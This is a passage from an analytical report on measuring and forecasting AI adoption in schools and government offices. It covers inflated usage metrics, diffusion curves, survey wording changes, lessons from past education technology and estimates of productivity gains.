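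These are better outcome measures than most AI projects in government report, because they come from the official case-tracking system rather than from opinions. But Gomes has no control group and compares each office only with itself a year earlier, so any other change between the two years could explain the improvement.

Several other things changed in the health department. The office handled 10% fewer cases in 2024, and a lighter load shortens queues even without AI. In 2023 it had also handled an emergency batch of cases close to their legal deadline. In October of that year, a decree set up the unit that Gomes came to lead. Processing time for one type of case fell from 17.8 days to 0.8, a drop so large that a change in procedure seems a likelier cause than faster drafting.

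The second office's results are harder to dismiss, because it handled 31% more cases in half the time. But Gomes joined as a special adviser at about the time the office began using AI, so an energetic new manager may account for some of the gain. He discloses that he devised the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the main report on the first. These roles give him much the same interest in the result as a seller has.

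Gomes concludes that a lack of training was the main barrier, but the cases don't separate the effect of training from that of permission. Before the course, staff who handled confidential disciplinary files had good reason to keep them out of a public chatbot. The method gave them a safe procedure and their boss's support for using it. Some American trainees in InnovateUS's data were also unsure whether they were allowed to use AI. The method probably helped, but a memo with clear rules might have had some of the same effect at lower cost.

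### When managers count usage

A department that has paid for an AI assistant will want to see staff use it. The easiest things to count are logins, prompts, tokens and agents (assistants that staff set up for a particular task), but all of these can rise without any more work getting done.

Staff can meet targets for AI use without doing more useful work with it. A team of 20 that sends 200 useful prompts a week can reach a target of 400 by splitting each question in two. If the target is tokens, staff can attach a 100-page manual where one page would do, and the agency pays for the model to process all of it. They can meet a login target by setting a browser tab to open every morning, much as teachers in England switched on electronic whiteboards and left them running all day. If the target is agents, an employee can create one and never open it again. The Pentagon reported more than 100,000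 agents in the spring and "hundreds of thousands" by June, but neither figure shows how many did anything useful.

There is good evidence from outside AI that public employees report work they have not done. In Khan and Mustafi's study, for example, health workers invented household visits. An AI log would at least show that somebody had typed something. But employees who would otherwise have filed false reports would instead use the tool just enough to appear in the log, which is harder to detect because the record is accurate.

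An agency that pays a flat fee of a dollar has little reason to discourage useless prompts, which cost it nothing and make the project look successful. Under token pricing, those prompts cost money, so a finance office has a reason to object, but the seller earns more when staff use more tokens.

A simple safeguard is to keep usage figures out of appraisals and team rankings, because the figures become less informative as soon as staff are judged by them. Managers can still use them to find out where people are stuck.

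### A record for one agency

Every kind of figure needed to judge an AI assistant already exists in at least one government, but none of the organisations above publishes them all.

| Figure | Closest published example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with a licence | 3.5 million American federal employees with access | How many of them opened the tool |
| Weekly users | About two-thirds of users in the British business department's pilot | Use after the three-month pilot |
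| Tasks done with the tool | The tasks that the department's evaluators watched | How often staff do each task in a normal week |
| Results | Processing times in the two Brazilian offices | A comparison with similar offices |

An agency that processes permits could publish four figures every quarter for the same staff: how many had a licence, how many used the assistant for work in an average week, how many applications they handled with its help, and how long applications took. It would also need to report errors and successful appeals, because staff may work faster by being less careful. To find out whether the assistant caused any improvement, the agency could introduce it in a randomly chosen half of its offices, and in the other half six months later. Most large agencies introduce software in stages anyway, so the main extra work would be choosing the offices at random and publishing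 the results even if they were disappointing.

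## Diffusion curves and what inflated counts do to them

A forecaster with a few years of adoption figures can fit a curve to them and extend it into the future. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time t. K is the ceiling, the level where the curve flattens. The midpoint t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, and b sets the speed of adoption. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade.

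A logistic curve is easier to fit on a log-odds scale, where it becomes a straight line. The odds of adoption, A/(K − A), are the ratio of those who have adopted to those who will but haven't yet. The logarithm of the odds is b(t − t₀), so the line has slope b and a forecaster can draw it through two points. But the forecaster has to choose K before calculating the odds, and with early data often chooses 100% for lack of a better estimate.

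Marketing researchers often prefer the model that Frank Bass published in 1969 for sales of consumer durables. *Impact of Information and Communication Technology on Individual Well-being* (2022) gives the equation as f(t)/(1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t). F is the share who have adopted and f is the rate at which new adopters are joining, so the left side is the rate of adoption among those who have not yet adopted. The coefficient p covers people who adopt regardless of what others do, perhaps because of advertising, and q covers those who copy earlier adopters.

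Inflated reports could affect actual purchases through q. Suppose p is 0.02 a year, q is 0.4, and 10% of schools own a tool. About 6% of the remaining schools will buy it in the next year. If head teachers believe a ministry's figure of 30% and act on it, the rate rises to 14%. The false figure then speeds up purchases without necessarily increasing use of the tool.

Researchers often fit these models to counts of availability or purchase, because those are the series they have. The 2022 study applied Bass's equation to telephone, mobile and broadband subscriptions. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that starts to slow down earlier than the logistic, to the number of people, from 2020 to 2024, whose language was covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational AI model. The curve showed "hyper-growth",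 without the usual slow start. This result describes supply rather than use, since one release can add hundreds of millions of speakers overnight, whether or not any of them open the model.

### Dates of purchase and dates of deployment

Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, warned that where the assimilation gap between purchase and deployment is wide, a forecaster who sees only the purchase curve may conclude that the technology is bound to become universal. According to a passage that Swanson quotes, the method can compare any two events, so it could compare a school's purchase with its first term of weekly use.

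Subtracting one share from the other is not enough to measure the gap, because some buyers have had the technology for years and others for a month. Statisticians handle this with survival analysis, and *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* draws on the standard textbooks on the method. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Applied to technology, it estimates the time from purchase to deployment, and buyers who haven't yet deployed are included for as long as researchers have observed them.

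Suppose 100 schools have bought a tool, 60 of them three years ago and 40 one year ago. Of the 60 earlier buyers, 12 deployed it in the first year after buying, 12 in the second and 6 in the third. Of the 40 later buyers, 8 deployed it within a year. By a simple count, 38 of the 100 schools have deployed the tool.

Survival analysis calculates the deployment rate for each year after purchase. In the first year, 20 of 100 schools deploy, so 80% are still waiting. Only the 48 remaining schools in the older group have a second year on record, and 12 of them, or a quarter, deploy. That leaves 60% waiting. In the third year, 6 of 36 deploy, which leaves 50%. So half of buyers deploy the tool within three years, compared with 38% in the simple count. If few owners use a tool while purchases are growing fast, that is partly because many of them bought it recently.

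Fichman and Kemerer found a very pronounced gap for computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. They found moderate but statistically significant gaps for relational databases, which store data in linked tables, and for fourth-generation languages, which let programmers write less code for common tasks.

They expected wide gaps where two conditions held. The first was increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it, which is a reason to buy early. The second was a knowledge barrier, meaning that the technology takes a lot of learning, which delays deployment after the purchase. Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, had already described the second condition. He cited a study in which 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used a year after their introduction, 25% were used by a single group, and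 5% were widely used but not to capacity. Teams' first projects with a new technology often went worse than projects with the old one. Estimates of the time to break even with CASE ran from about six months to more than two years, so some firms probably gave up before breaking even.

A firm that is still learning to use a technology will eventually appear in the deployment figures, but one that has given up on it won't. Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, simulated a population of firms in which the gap between buying a technology and deploying it first widens, because firms imitate each other's purchases before they know how to use them, and then narrows as knowledge spreads. The gap peaks later for complex technologies and earlier for those with obvious advantages. They also note that it can stop closing if firms no longer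 share what they know or the technology becomes obsolete. The simulation shows that a gap can close by itself, but not how often this happens.

### Arrival and intensity across countries

In country-level data spanning two centuries, economists have found a similar split between having a technology and using it much. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 major technologies in 139 countries. They found that one curve describes a technology's spread fairly well everywhere, once it is shifted sideways and vertically for each country. The sideways shift is the adoption lag, or how late the technology arrived, and the vertical shift is what they call the intensity of adoption.

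Their measure of intensity is the amount of a technology in a country relative to the size of its economy, such as telephone lines for a given GDP, rather than a user's intensity of use. It mixes how many people have the technology with how much of it they have. A telephone line is also an installation, so their figures don't measure how many calls people made on it.

The average lag was 42 years, but lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin (2016) wrote that by the time of mobile phones and the internet, new technologies were arriving in developed and developing countries within very few years of each other. The gap in intensity of use, however, widened. Intensity was on average 47% as high in non-Western countries as in Western ones, and the difference was larger for recent technologies than for old ones. A count of countries with internet access in 2000 would have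 shown one divide closing but missed a more important one that was opening. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in the spread of technology account for 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000.

Comin and Mestieri could separate late arrival from low intensity because their curves bend. In their model, a new technology's productivity rises fast at first, as a country adds successive versions of it, and then more slowly. If a country has little of a technology and its curve is still steep, the technology probably arrived recently. If the curve is low and nearly flat, the technology arrived long ago and people use little of it. Telling these cases apart requires a series long enough to show the bend, which nobody has for AI in schools. The study also covers countries rather than school districts, so it is evidence that arrival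 and intensity can diverge for a very long time, but it does not estimate the gap in a public institution.

### A delay or a low ceiling

Suppose a ministry reports that the share of schools with an AI tool rose from 20% to 50% in two years. An independent survey finds that the share with regular use, defined as weekly use by at least a quarter of a school's teachers, rose from 4% to 10%.

With a ceiling of 100%, the odds of reported adoption went from 0.25 to 1, so they doubled each year and b is 0.69. Reported adoption reaches 90%, where the odds are 9, shortly after year 5. The odds of regular use went from 0.042 to 0.111, so b is 0.49 and regular use reaches 90% in about year 11. A forecaster who mistook reported adoption for regular use would predict 90% about six years too early.

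That is the better of the two outcomes. Regular use was a fifth of reported adoption at both dates, and it may stay at a fifth, in which case it levels off at 20% of schools and never reaches 90%. The two survey results fit this curve as well as the other, and they fit a logistic curve with any ceiling above 10%, because the curve has three unknowns and there are only two points.

| Year | Reported adoption | Regular use if the ceiling is 100% | If it is 50% | If it is 20% |
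|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 67% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 4 | 80% | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 89% | 33% | 27% | 18% |
| 11 | Over 99% | 90% | 48% | 20% |

A third survey in year 3 would hardly help. With a random sample of 400 schools, the margin of error around 15% is about 3.5 points either way, wider than the difference between the three forecasts. A survey in year 4 could probably rule out either 20% or 100%, but it couldn't distinguish 50% from 100%. By then the ministry would have reported that four schools in five had the tool, and would probably have decided whether to pay for it again.

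The reports don't resolve the matter either, since they are identical in all three cases. The reasons for low use are better evidence. If teachers say they haven't had time to learn the tool, a delay is more likely, and if they tried it and went back to the old way of working, a low ceiling is more likely. South Korean teachers saw no great benefit in the AI textbooks, which suggests a low ceiling for that product, though not for AI in general.

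### When the measure changes

Exaggeration distorts a forecast less when its rate is constant. If reports are always 1.5 times the true figure, the reported series is still a logistic curve with the same speed and midpoint, but its ceiling is 1.5 times the true ceiling. Forecasters usually fix the ceiling at 100%, however, so part of the exaggeration distorts the estimated speed.

Suppose real use rises from 20% to 40% in two years, and a forecaster fits a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling to four sets of reports.

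| Reports | Reported rise | Fitted speed (b) | Forecast date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% to 40% | 0.49 | Year 7 |
| Always 1.5 times real use | 30% to 60% | 0.63 | Year 5 |
| Exaggeration grows from 1.2 to 1.6 times | 24% to 64% | 0.86 | Year 4 |
| Exaggeration falls from 2 to 1.2 times | 40% to 48% | 0.16 | Year 16 |

The last row is what a ministry might see after it starts checking its schools' returns. Use has doubled in two years, but adoption seems to have almost stopped.

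Official vaccination figures show how large the error can be. In Gavi's early years, official worldwide coverage rose from 81% to 90%, while coverage measured by surveys rose from 69% to 74%. On the log-odds scale with a ceiling of 100%, the official line is three times as steep. Extended from 2006, it reaches 95% coverage in about six years, while the survey line takes more than forty. Neither line is a sensible forecast, because coverage that high depends on reaching the most remote families, but governments and donors could easily have drawn the official one.

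Changing a survey's wording has the same effect even when everybody answers honestly. The main official source on AI in American businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. From September 2023 to October 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions", which also covers marketing, accounting and administration. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists at the St. Louis Fed and several universities, reports that the measured share of firms using AI went from about 10% to 17%, and attributes the jump to the new wording rather than a surge in use.

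Under the old wording, the share was about 7% in the first quarter of 2025 and 10% by October, which implies a b of about 0.6 a year with a ceiling of 100%. A forecaster who ignored the change in wording and compared the 7% with the 17% recorded under the new wording would get a b of about 1.2. Starting from 17% at the end of 2025, the share of firms would reach 90% in early 2029 with the higher b and in early 2032 with the lower b, so ignoring the change brings the forecast forward by three years.

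Later figures fit the slower speed better. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Even a steady rise from 17% to 20% over that period would mean a diffusion speed, b, of only about 0.5. The period is short, though, and between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

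Adoption had sped up before the bureau changed the question, so the new wording doesn't explain all of the acceleration. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, the commentator Dror Poleg used only responses to the old wording and found that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. He estimated the date of the break from the data and calls the result exploratory. An S-curve also gains more points each year throughout its lower half, so some of the steepening would have happened even if the curve's rate parameter had stayed constant.

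The new wording probably still misses some use. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a survey that asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. In European countries, the share that say yes is on average five times the share that use AI in production. If the same relationship held in the United States, the 7% of early 2025 would correspond to about 34%, twice what the revised American question found at the end of that year. The old and new American questions may also have different ceilings, since a plumbing firm that uses AI to write advertisements would count under the new wording but might never count under the old one.

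### Hidden use makes forecasts too slow

Official counts are too low when staff use tools that their institution hasn't recorded. Suppose official adoption of AI in a country's government offices rises from 5% to 10% in two years, while the share of staff who use it weekly, mostly on private accounts, rises from 25% to 45%. On logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, official adoption reaches 90% in about year 14 and weekly use in about year 7. Most of the difference comes from the starting level, since the growth rates are fairly close (0.37 and 0.45 per year).

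The forecast can then go from too slow to too fast. If the government buys licences for most of its offices in year 3, official adoption might jump from about 14% to 60%. A line through those two points would reach 90% within another year, even though many of the new licence holders were already using AI.

American business data are a reason for some caution about how much AI use is hidden. Surveys of workers found that about 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the Census question put adoption by firms at 5% to 7%, and some researchers wondered whether employees were using AI without their employers' knowledge. The St. Louis Fed economists think the narrowness of the Census question explains most of the gap. The surveys also measure different units, workers in one case and firms in the other. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts a firm with three employees the same as one with three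 thousand, and larger firms are more likely to use AI. In the spring of 2026, the rate was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

Public institutions may have more hidden use than this implies. In the ten-country survey, the same public employees reported both their own use and their organisation's adoption, so the difference can't come from counting workers in one case and firms in the other. A survey of how often staff use AI is therefore a better starting point than any count of institutions for forecasting how fast staff take it up, provided the question stays the same from year to year.

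### Better forecasts from the same figures

Fichman and Kemerer advised recording when organisations deploy a technology, as well as or instead of when they acquire it, and fitting the curve to the deployment dates. Schools and offices could do this cheaply for tools that keep logs. A school's deployment date could be the first month in which, say, a quarter of teachers used the tool every week, so a login on the day of the training course wouldn't count.

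Purchase figures remain useful if the forecaster models them together with use. Suppose buyers deploy a tool at the rates in the earlier example (20% within a year, 40% within two and 50% within three), and none deploy it after that. If 20 of 100 schools buy it at the start, 15 a year later and 15 the year after, then in year 3 there are 50 owners and 19 users (10 from the earliest group, 6 from the next and 3 from the last). Even if no more schools buy it, the number of users rises to 25 by year 5. The forecaster can therefore use purchases to predict later use, and can estimate the ceiling on use from the behaviour of past buyers instead of guessing. The weak point is the assumption that later buyers will behave like earlier ones. Keen schools tend to buy first, so the true figure may be lower, but later schools can also learn from them.

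Correcting exaggerated reports also requires an independent survey. A forecaster can treat each official figure as real use multiplied by an inflation factor, and use the survey to estimate that factor. One survey gives the factor only on one date, so it takes at least two to tell whether it is rising or falling. The earlier table showed that a changing factor damages a forecast more than a constant one. Without regular surveys, the factor can grow unnoticed for years, as it did in Ethiopia's vaccination figures.

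A change of wording is easier to handle because its date is known. The forecaster adds a one-off step to the straight line at that date, so the slope reflects only changes within each period. For the Census series this gives a b of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, instead of 1.2. Asking both versions of the question for a few months would be better still, because the forecaster could then measure the step instead of inferring it. Adding a step also works when a ministry tightens an audit or starts to exclude planned purchases.

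The ceiling is the hardest part to correct because early data reveal so little about it. A flat series, such as the recent share of American teachers who use AI at all, could be either a ceiling or a pause. The ceiling can also move, since a better or cheaper tool may attract people who rejected an earlier version, and AI models have improved quickly.

It is better to forecast with several ceilings and publish the range. For the AI tool in schools, ceilings of 20%, 50% and 100% give regular use of between 18% and 33% in year 5, which is narrow enough to plan a training budget around. In year 11 the range is 20% to 90%. The average of the three forecasts is 53%, which is close to the result for the 50% ceiling but far from the other two, so a ministry that planned for it would most likely expect far too much use or far too little.

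## Past school technology as a guide to the pace of AI

Early data can't show where a diffusion curve will flatten, so forecasters also reason from how earlier technologies spread. For schools and government offices, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier tools spread quickly on paper and slowly in practice.
2. The causes lay in the institutions: their timetables, training, purchasing and habits.
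3. Those causes remain.
4. So AI will spread slowly in public institutions too.

The argument holds up fairly well for AI products that an institution buys and that require people to work differently, but much less well for tools that staff adopt on their own.

### Two versions of the argument

*What past education technology failures can teach us*, an article for The Conversation, is by Justin Reich, who co-wrote the study of edX's course records. Reich recalls that Thomas Edison declared in 1922 that film strips would soon replace all school textbooks. Reich says he has never come across a country, state or city whose schools rapidly adopted a new digital technology and whose students gained lasting benefits.

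Reich's best example is his own teaching. From 2003 he taught students to judge websites with checklists that told them to look for citations, proper formatting and an "about" page. The first peer-reviewed study of effective methods came out in 2019. Novices who used the checklist methods did very badly at telling truth from fiction, while experts quickly left a page to see what other sources said about it. He expects equally good evidence about AI to take a decade or more.

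This argument is about how long the benefits take, so it doesn't show that use will be slow. Students readily took up web search while their teachers were still teaching it badly. Reich has found no success story, which isn't surprising because few rapid adoptions had a comparison group good enough to reveal one. Even the evaluation of England's whiteboards left it unclear whether the boards had caused the gains in mathematics.

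In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's transformative effects across the whole economy to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to adopt the product happen at different speeds. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading law firms to use the tool.

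In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits diffusion again, into early adoption by individuals, which surveys measure, and adaptation by organisations, which economic indicators measure. The slides compare the 40% of American adults who use generative AI with the 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours spent using it. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor revise one part of their argument. They had first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and they now write that they were wrong. In the 1990s people had to save up for a computer and a slow connection, and they got used to the internet gradually. A new AI capability reaches every user at once, so each has to decide immediately whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion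 only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

They also concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. The thesis is also partly a recommendation, because they believe that many of the limits on AI do and should lie outside the technology, in laws and institutions. If a government scrapped those limits, the forecast would fail, but this wouldn't prove anything about how people normally take up technology.

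### Tools that schools kept

Judgments about how often school technology fails depend on which tools people remember. *The Collapsing Dream of Ed Tech in the Schools* (Berkshire, 2026) refers readers to Audrey Watters's list of the 100 worst educational technology debacles of the 2010s. That list can't show how often school technology fails, because it leaves out the successes. Laptops and MOOCs also became famous partly because their promoters promised so much. *Effort to Debunk Education Technology Falters by Overstating Its Own Case*, a review in Education Next, makes a related complaint about Reich's book on the subject.

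Some tools did become routine. When the pandemic closed schools, most learners got video lectures and digital worksheets, according to MIT's page on the book *Failure to Disrupt*. The worksheets came through learning management systems, the websites where teachers set work and students hand it in. This was a success for adoption, since two kinds of software reached most learners when schools needed them. The page presents it as a disappointment because adaptive tutors and AI had been expected to do more.

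Schools kept using technology after they reopened. *Post-COVID, cramming edtech in schools goes wild* (Horn, 2023) cites Conor Williams, a researcher who visited nearly 100 American classrooms in six months and couldn't recall one without a computer screen projected at the front. Email caught on earlier and with less help. In 1999, teachers who seldom taught with computers were already emailing colleagues from their home computers.

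These tools let people do something they already did. In a lecture at MIT, Reich said that Quizlet, an app for making and sharing flashcards, might be the most widely adopted educational software in American secondary schools, and that everyone knows what to do with flashcards. He has also suggested, according to MIT News, that schools may already be well adapted to what they are trying to do, which leaves new technology little to improve. Familiar tools also have limits. Kappan, an education magazine, pointed out that a remote class built on video calls and a learning management system can't offer the same range of activities as a room with desks, paper and a teacher.

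Judging by past school technology, a tool that does a familiar job faster can become routine within a few years, but one that requires teachers to reorganise their lessons may take one or two decades, or may never catch on. Drafting an email or a worksheet with AI is a familiar job done faster, as with Quizlet, while handing part of a lesson to an AI tutor requires reorganisation, as laptops did. The surveys fit this division so far. Most public employees who use generative AI write emails with it, while most American principals say it almost never replaces whole-class teaching.

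### Slow institutions or weak products

A better product would run into the same delays as past school technology if institutions caused those delays, but it could spread quickly through the same schools if the earlier products were poor.

South Korea provides a near test of whether school conditions explain how much teachers use a technology. Its high school teachers mostly ignored the official AI textbooks in 2025, but a year later most reported using other generative AI. Timetables, training and exams were much the same, so they can't explain most of the difference. Institutions do explain why so many schools signed up for textbooks their teachers didn't want.

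Technology scholar Lee Vinsel reaches a similar view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), drawing on decades of research on how people take up tools. He thinks that people keep using a tool only as far as they find it useful, whatever the hype, and that the uptake of generative AI has been ordinary and even boring. He adds that when managers impose a tool, they are the ones who decide to adopt it. This describes the Korean textbooks well, although the managers couldn't make anyone open them.

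Some barriers that look institutional also depend on the product. The short periods at Las Montañas interfered with computer use much less once teachers could bring laptops into their own rooms, and a timetable hardly limits a teacher who uses a phone to plan the next day's lesson.

### What is different about AI

Reich makes an exception for AI, which he calls an "arrival technology" because schools didn't choose it as they chose desktop computers and smartboards. He says it "crashes the party and then starts rearranging the furniture". This exception weakens the first premise more than he acknowledges, because when staff take up a tool before their employer buys it, actual use exceeds what official records show.

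The speed of improvement also affects adoption. Teachers in the 1990s waited about ten years for a classroom computer that suited an ordinary lesson. A teacher who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 could try a much better one the following year, so a rejection is weaker evidence that adoption will stay low. But fast improvement can also put people off. American teachers grew tired of experts whose advice on computers changed every few years, and an office that has just trained its staff on one AI system may not want to start again. Fast improvement probably does more to encourage individuals, who can switch tools in an afternoon, and more to discourage institutions, which sign contracts and write policies.

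Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision, change who has to decide whether to adopt AI. Suppose a permit office has 50 case officers, and a fifth of those not yet using an AI assistant start using one each year. After three years, about half of the officers use one. Suppose instead that the office has an agent check every application for missing documents before an officer sees it. No officer has to learn anything, and the share of applications that AI handles goes from zero to 100% on the day the head of the office approves the agent. If approval takes three years, the agent handles no applications in that time, and a forecaster sees no adoption until the jump.

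Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of ChatGPT's thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Users no longer had to choose a model themselves, so the increase didn't depend on their learning a new habit. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a product improvement, which it is, but it also shows that low use can reflect awkward design as well as slow learning.

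The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) lists long time lags and the need for complementary investments among the factors that slowed earlier technologies and still apply. It also identifies ways AI differs from those technologies, including the unusually wide range of work it can be used for. A chatbot can help both a school's teachers and its bookkeeper, whereas a school laptop was of little use to the bookkeeper. This range gives institutions more ways to start using AI, but it doesn't speed up adoption for any one use.

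### Barriers that remain

Legal responsibility is the hardest barrier to remove with a better model. If an agent wrongly refuses somebody a permit, the office is responsible, so its head may reasonably keep a person in charge of each decision. Medicine gives some idea of the effect. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most American doctors use AI for something, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They credit malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation with keeping doctors careful. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so that share has probably risen, but doctors are still liable.

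Procurement rules still apply to anything an institution buys, even though American agencies could get a chatbot for a dollar. Timetables still limit use by pupils, since a class that works with an AI tutor has to give up something else. It is harder to predict whether a better tool would increase trust. In the Scottish survey, staff who had an approved assistant but did not use it rated their trust in AI very low. Even large benefits may not overcome such barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

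The central disagreement is about whether better AI can remove the barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of them lie outside the technology, so better models won't help much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes more of the problem to the models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he argues that even strong models can't simply take over office jobs because they lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. If that is the obstacle in a benefits office, a model that learns the job as a new employee does would remove it, but such a model wouldn't remove a legal requirement for an official's signature. Public institutions have both kinds of obstacle, but probably more legal ones than most private firms do.

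oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, raises a problem with the reasoning itself. The early effects of AI may well be gradual, but it doesn't follow that AI belongs in the same class as past technologies, because a much faster one could also start gradually. This is a fair objection, since the same early figures can fit very different curves.

### What current forecasts predict

Skill at forecasting AI's capabilities doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting its diffusion, meaning how much people will use it. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

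*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecast of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works. The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, the project's most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4%.

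These are forecasts of capability. A company could reach the first milestone with its own staff and computers, and neither milestone requires any school or council to use AI.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress than Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is another forecast of capability if it means AI will be able to do all work, but if it means AI will actually do the work, hospitals and ministries also have to be ready to use it by then.

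In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI specialists and economists how much AI would be used at work. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that implies a speed of about 0.3 a year, roughly half the speed at which American firms have been adopting AI. The experts therefore expected hours of use to grow more slowly than the number of users. They answered before METR's estimate, and some might give a higher figure now.

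Microsoft estimates AI use by country from its own usage records, adjusted for its share of each market. It estimates that about 16% of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States and 64% in the United Arab Emirates. In South Korea the share rose from about 26% in the first half of the year to 31% in the second, while the share of schools with the official AI textbooks fell by half. Textbook adoption was therefore a misleading measure of AI use in the country as a whole.

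Stanford's 2026 AI Index put global AI adoption much higher, at more than 50%, according to a West Virginia University newsletter. Use can't have tripled in a few months, so the two global figures must differ mainly in who was counted or what counted as adoption.

| Source | What the figure describes | Figure | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Capability: AI that could replace the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 | Tests, and judgement about what a company would prefer |
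| Patel, on Erdil | Full automation | Median date 2040 | Depends on whether AI must be able to do the work or actually do it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Intensity of use in American work | 18% of hours in 2030 | Surveys that ask workers about their hours |
| Microsoft | People who used generative AI in a six-month period | About 16% worldwide in late 2025 | Usage records, with a low threshold |

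None of these figures measures nominal adoption, but many natural forecasting questions about public institutions would. Suppose a forecasting site had asked in January 2025 whether at least 30% of South Korean schools would adopt the AI textbooks by March. The answer was yes, although only about 3% of eligible students used them regularly. A question about how many AI uses American agencies will list next year has a similar flaw, since NASA alone added about 400 entries by changing what it counted. Forecasters who did well on such questions would have shown that they understood how ministries report adoption. A better question would set a threshold and name an independent source, such as Gallup's figure for the share of teachers who say they use AI at least weekly.

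### Schools, software firms and laboratories

Even if AI spreads slowly in schools, it may spread faster elsewhere, because the delays in schools came from features that software firms and AI laboratories mostly lack. In a laboratory, the people who buy a tool often use it, and the staff can rewrite it if it annoys them. They also learn quickly whether it works. A programmer can test a piece of code in seconds, while schools took about 16 years to learn that their checklists for judging websites didn't work. Mistakes in schools also do more harm, since a bad teaching method can set a class back a year, whereas a failed laboratory experiment wastes some computing time.

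In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) treats AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify as a clue to what it will do for AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The history of school technology is little evidence against that forecast, because results in schools are slow to appear and hard to measure.

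Faster progress in AI laboratories is also weak evidence that public institutions will officially adopt AI faster, because it may not speed up procurement. But the laboratories' products reach teachers and clerks directly, through the phones and accounts they already have, so faster progress will probably raise informal use well before it raises official use.

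## From adoption rates to economic effects

Economists who estimate how much AI will add to output need an adoption rate, and the result rises in proportion to the rate they choose. For an organisation whose staff use AI as an assistant, the calculation has four parts:

gain in output = share of staff who use AI regularly × share of their hours that AI assists × share of that time it saves × share of the saved time that goes into useful work

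Time saved with AI doesn't always lead to more work getting done. A clerk who finishes a report early may start on another case, go home on time or wait two days for a signature.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff who each work 40 hours a week. A quarter of them use AI regularly, for 10% of their hours, so staff use AI for 1,000 hours of work a week. It saves 25% of that time, or 250 hours, and staff put half of the saved time into other useful work. The agency gains 125 hours out of 40,000, or 0.31%, which is about what three more employees would add.

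If the agency's finance director knows only that 80% of staff have a licence, and assumes that they turn all the saved time into work, the estimated gain rises to 2%, or the work of 20 employees, more than six times as much. Counting licences instead of regular users multiplies the estimate by 3.2, and assuming that no saved time is lost doubles the result.

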